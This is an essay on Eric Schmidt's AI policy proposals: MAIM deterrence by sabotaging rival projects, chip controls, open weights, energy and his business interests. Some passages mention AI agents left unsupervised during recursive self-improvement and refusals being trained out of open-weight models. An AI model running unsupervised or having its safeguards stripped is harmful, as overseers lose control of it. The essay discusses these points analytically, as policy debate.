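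Even if the danger is real, a government has to recognise it in time, which is harder than detecting a missile launch because AI research is automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because gradual progress never gives a rival an obvious moment to act. The share of AI research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose steeply during 2026, but nobody can say what percentage should alarm Beijing. Even with inside access, METR could only estimate the speed-up there, and a foreign intelligence service might have less evidence when deciding whether to attack.

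Hendrycks and Khoja say the strategy does name a red line, a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no people involved. They also think vaguer lines can deter. Their example is that American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how bad it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could stop supervising its agents without anyone outside knowing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, also objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines.

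Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration declared in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data centre would be more provocative. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and if the American government expected them to think so, it would ignore their threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence requires the main governments to share some basic beliefs about the danger, and that there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". It also opposes a race, which it predicts would raise the risk of nuclear escalation too, and leaves open whether racing or sabotage is more dangerous.

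Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even start a war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' models or stealing them. That is a fair reply, since governments would be tempted to attack even if nobody had named the practice. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of such attacks, which would make it easier for a government that had misjudged its rival's progress to defend an unjustified attack.

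### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAD works because a state can see an attack coming, knows who launched it and can be confident that enough of its weapons will survive to retaliate. They doubt that any of these conditions is assured with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They argue that a state would disrupt a project because the project itself was threatening, and that the fear of sabotage could deter a rival even if it couldn't tell who the saboteur was. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

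The United States could bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 without fear of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so either would risk much more by bombing the other's data centres.

An equation shows what an AI race lacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction worth D, and in either case the attack costs I. The state breaks even when the prize is worth

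V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth 102 to justify it. If the other side's missiles would probably survive, so that the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth 910. A greater threat of destruction or a more secure arsenal on the other side gives the attacker more reason to wait.

In the model of an AGI race, waiting brings no such safety, because a rival's AI could cause a global catastrophe anyway. The loser also cannot retaliate, since the model assumes that the winner dominates in every domain. The model leaves out sabotage, which is how MAIM would make racing less attractive. But the threat of sabotage may not be enough to deter a state from racing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the RAND Corporation, a policy research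 organisation, argues that a state that stops its project ends up in about the same place as one that loses it to sabotage, because both lose the programme. If superintelligence were worth a hundred times what the project cost, a better than one-in-a-hundred chance of escaping sabotage would justify trying, unless the rival threatened something worse.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Having to protect its data centres would leave that state less money for research, and its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions clear. Threats aimed specifically at recursion might also persuade it to choose a safer method. This is a reasonable defence of the more modest idea that sabotage slows a race and makes the racing state's intentions clearer, without necessarily preventing the race.

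Wildeford and Delaney also found it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction of what states would do or a recommendation. The defender who replied to them admitted that the original could have been clearer, and treated MAIM as both. Delaney later restated the strategy in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing. A reader can find this forecast plausible without wanting any government to base its policy on it.

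Several critics share the aim but would pursue it differently. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the strategy as proposed doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. In 2023 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His proposal puts the agreement before the threat, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to lead to an agreement. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

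The sharpest contrast with MAIM comes from Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also for RAND. They want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that expectations of a decisive first-mover advantage no longer drive an all-out race. MAIM deters bids for dominance by keeping AI projects vulnerable, whereas their strategy would prepare the country to withstand a rival's success. Their approach is better if a lead in AI turns out to be temporary, but resilience wouldn't help if the first superintelligence could overwhelm every defence.

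### Electricity, immigration and adoption

Schmidt's energy proposals do not depend on any theory of superintelligence. He made them on 9 April 2025 to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, at a hearing that its chairman said grew out of Schmidt's Library of Congress presentation on *Genesis*, the book he co-wrote with Henry Kissinger (Guthrie, 2025). In his written testimony, Schmidt asked for federal investment in high-capacity transmission lines, advanced nuclear power, fusion, long-duration storage and stronger cybersecurity for the grid. He wanted energy so abundant that it would be nearly free, partly to offset the cost of American labour.

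When he spoke to the committee, he was less particular about the source of energy. According to Futurism, he asked for energy "in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever", and quickly. The written proposals include no change to permitting. This is a striking omission because the plan depends on speed, and a long transmission line in the United States can need a decade of approvals before construction starts.

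The grid would still need improving if the AI boom slowed. Schmidt describes its equipment as outdated and vulnerable to extreme weather, cyberattacks and physical attack. How much to build is less certain. If demand fell far short of the 92 gigawatts he has spoken of, households could end up paying for lines and power stations they didn't need.

He also asked for a small Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, ideally led by the vice president. It would choose critical technologies, draw up national plans for them and coordinate the agencies involved. The commission he chaired had recommended such a council in 2021, and four years later he complained that nobody had created one.

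*Superintelligence Strategy* gives skilled immigration more attention than Schmidt's testimony does. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make it easier for AI scientists to come to the United States and stay, and they treat this as separate from the dispute over illegal immigration. In his testimony, Schmidt credits the American lead partly to the country's ability to attract talent from abroad, but he doesn't include immigration among his five priorities for federal action. Easier immigration for AI scientists would fit badly with a Manhattan Project, which would probably have to exclude many foreign researchers to protect its secrets.

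Schmidt comes closest to disagreeing with the San Francisco consensus when he argues for wide adoption of AI, a case he made with Selina Xu, who works on China and AI policy in his office. Their first *New York Times* essay on the subject, in May 2025, described how quickly China had changed. When Schmidt and Kissinger met China's top leaders in July 2023, the leaders didn't appear to grasp the power of AI. Xu returned 19 months later and found people discussing DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, over dinner, while drones delivered food and humanoid robots danced on the country's most-watched television programme, according to the passage in New Savanna's *The Middle Kingdom Rising* (2025).

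That August, the two argued that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI, as Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* puts it. They faulted American companies for concentrating on AGI and praised China for applying AI throughout society. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, support the criticism and say pursuing AGI through language models distracts companies from practical applications and other kinds of AI. But they warn that China's success in spreading AI doesn't mean it has given up on AGI.

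Of Schmidt's proposals, wider adoption of AI would lose the least value if superintelligence came late. People who regard AI as a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would also think that most of the benefit comes from adoption. But someone certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2028 might see little point in spending the years until then teaching small firms to use today's models. Schmidt urges both adoption and preparation for superintelligence, as a person unsure of the date reasonably might.

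### Open-weight models

Schmidt worries that Chinese companies are gaining influence by publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can run and modify a model whose weights are published. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he contrasted China's open weights with the more closed American approach and said they made Chinese models easier for the rest of the world to adopt. In his testimony that April, he had asked the government to support open-source AI in the West with infrastructure, to speed up innovation and increase transparency, "while developing necessary safeguards".

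The safeguards matter because *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that open weights could spread dangerous abilities, such as guiding a terrorist through engineering a virus or attacking a power grid. A company that runs such a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious ones and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these controls, and users with modest skill can train the refusals away.

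The two views are compatible if governments and companies judge each model by what it can do. A model that helps a business write software could be open, while one that gives expert help with biological weapons would stay closed. Most businesses and foreign governments need a cheap, capable system they can run themselves, so they could still get the benefits of openness if the most dangerous models were not published.

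Such a threshold would be hard for the United States to maintain alone. If Chinese developers are about six months behind and publish what they build, an American refusal to publish would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about six months. Schmidt's two positions therefore require an understanding with China about open weights, and he called in his testimony for the two countries to discuss risks such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.

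Openness also affects deterrence. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney argued that stealing a rival's model reduces the gap between states, and publishing the model would do the same without a theft. Open models could therefore make governments less afraid of each other, but they could also make terrorists more dangerous to all of them.

### Chip controls and the distance to China

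In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Schmidt and his co-authors compare advanced AI chips to the materials used in nuclear weapons and want governments to know where the chips are. They are concerned about terrorists and smugglers as well as China. They also want more chip factories in the United States, which would be useful however soon recursive self-improvement arrives, because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply. According to Broadband Breakfast, Schmidt also urged Congress to rebuild domestic manufacturing.

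Schmidt has become more doubtful about keeping chips from China. In September 2025 he said that American restrictions had slowed China's progress towards AGI. By the spring of 2026 he said that the controls were becoming less effective and that China was about six months behind.

Schmidt's view of the AI race between the United States and China has shifted back and forth. In November 2024 he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) called a shift from his earlier remarks there. In April 2025 he told Congress that America led but that the gap was closing. That December, again at Harvard, he thought China might fall behind for lack of capital, according to Chang, in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. Some of these changes probably reflect real events, such as DeepSeek's success, and "ahead" can refer to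 the best model, to robots or to the number of users. But his answers have varied too much to base a policy on any one of them.

Other evidence supports his doubts about the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee was advancing several new export control bills, argues that restrictions on hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. An export ban also has less effect when Beijing itself is rejecting the chips. The Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May none had bought one because Beijing objected, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

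How much this matters depends on the timeline, because a six-month lead is small in ordinary business but could be decisive at the start of a recursion. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the Trump administration's loosening of the controls "nuts". But he and Tal Feldman also wrote in January 2026 that many decisions about chips depend on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. Another commentary from Brookings finds that the administration may be right to loosen the controls if superintelligence isn't imminent, because American companies could then gain more from selling chips around the world than the country would lose.

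### Winning the race and deterring it

Schmidt told Congress in April 2025 that systems more intelligent than people could emerge within a decade. "We need to get there first," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast. His written testimony included the line "We are in a race, and we must win." The revised version of *Superintelligence Strategy*, dated five days later, still warns that rivals would sabotage a state that tried to build superintelligence first.

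The two statements agree if winning means having the stronger economy, the better chips and the most widely used models. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends competing in these ways. In *How the U.S. Can Lead*, his *TIME* essay that December, Schmidt (2025) described the AI race as several overlapping contests, so a country could try to win some of them and leave others alone. But "there" in his remark to Congress meant superintelligence, and in the *TIME* essay he still wrote that AGI could shift the global balance of power and that American laboratories led the push towards it.

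Rivals might also let the United States arrive first if it let them inspect the project and shared the benefits. Schmidt hasn't explained why China would agree. Under MAIM, a country tolerates a rival's project only while it can see and stop that project, so the leading country would never have the control that makes being first so valuable.

American companies make the strain worse. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote Dario Amodei saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The strategy is supposed to deter something close to this. If the United States wins the race the way its companies intend, it will cross a line that Schmidt drew in one of his own proposals.

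Deterrence also depends on what rivals believe about each other's intentions. When a prominent adviser tells Congress that America must reach superintelligence first, Chinese officials have a reason to expect an American bid. Wang was even blunter. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell the president "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Six weeks later he co-authored the case against a crash programme to win it.

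Schmidt seems to want the United States to be ahead in everything short of a bid for sole control. That aim is coherent, but outsiders would find it hard to tell a lead from a bid for sole control, for the same reasons that recursive self-improvement is hard to detect. Schmidt didn't mention any limit when he said at the Abundance Summit in March 2026 that America should do "whatever it takes" to win.

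### Schmidt's business interests

Schmidt would profit from several of the policies he recommends. His data centre company and Anthropic, in which he reportedly owns a large stake, both need the electricity he asks the government to help supply. Restrictions on its Chinese competitors could also help Anthropic.

The clearest overlap is in space. In his April 2025 testimony, Schmidt asked for "significant federal investment in next-generation space infrastructure" and for policies to help commercial space companies. He had taken charge of the rocket company Relativity Space the month before. The testimony mentions his national security commission and SCSP but not Relativity Space, and the witness list in Iyer (2025), in *Transcript*, identifies him only as SCSP's chair.

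Fortune (2020) had already noted, in an article on federal research money, that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and had a huge holding in Alphabet. It wrote that he and several politicians appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance to create urgency about funding. Transformer makes a broader charge against Wang, the investor Marc Andreessen and others, arguing that the story of a race with China serves the people who tell it.

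His connections also make his advice valuable. In The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found it hard to name another American who had served at such high levels in both Silicon Valley and national security. Few people without investments in AI know as much about it as he does, and a government that refused to listen to investors would lose much of the available expertise.

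Schmidt's defenders can also reply that a proposal is good or bad whoever benefits from it. An independent forecast from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres will use far more electricity by 2028, so Congress didn't have to rely on his word. His interests also don't explain everything he proposes. Deterring recursive self-improvement would stop Anthropic from finishing the research loop that investors hope will make it valuable, and he criticised the companies he invests in for chasing AGI in his essay with Xu.

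The reply is weaker where Schmidt is the source. His estimate that China is six months behind supports both his doubts about chip controls and his refusal to slow down, but he doesn't explain how he reached it. He has a large stake in an American AI company, so his word alone is weak evidence of how close its competitors are.
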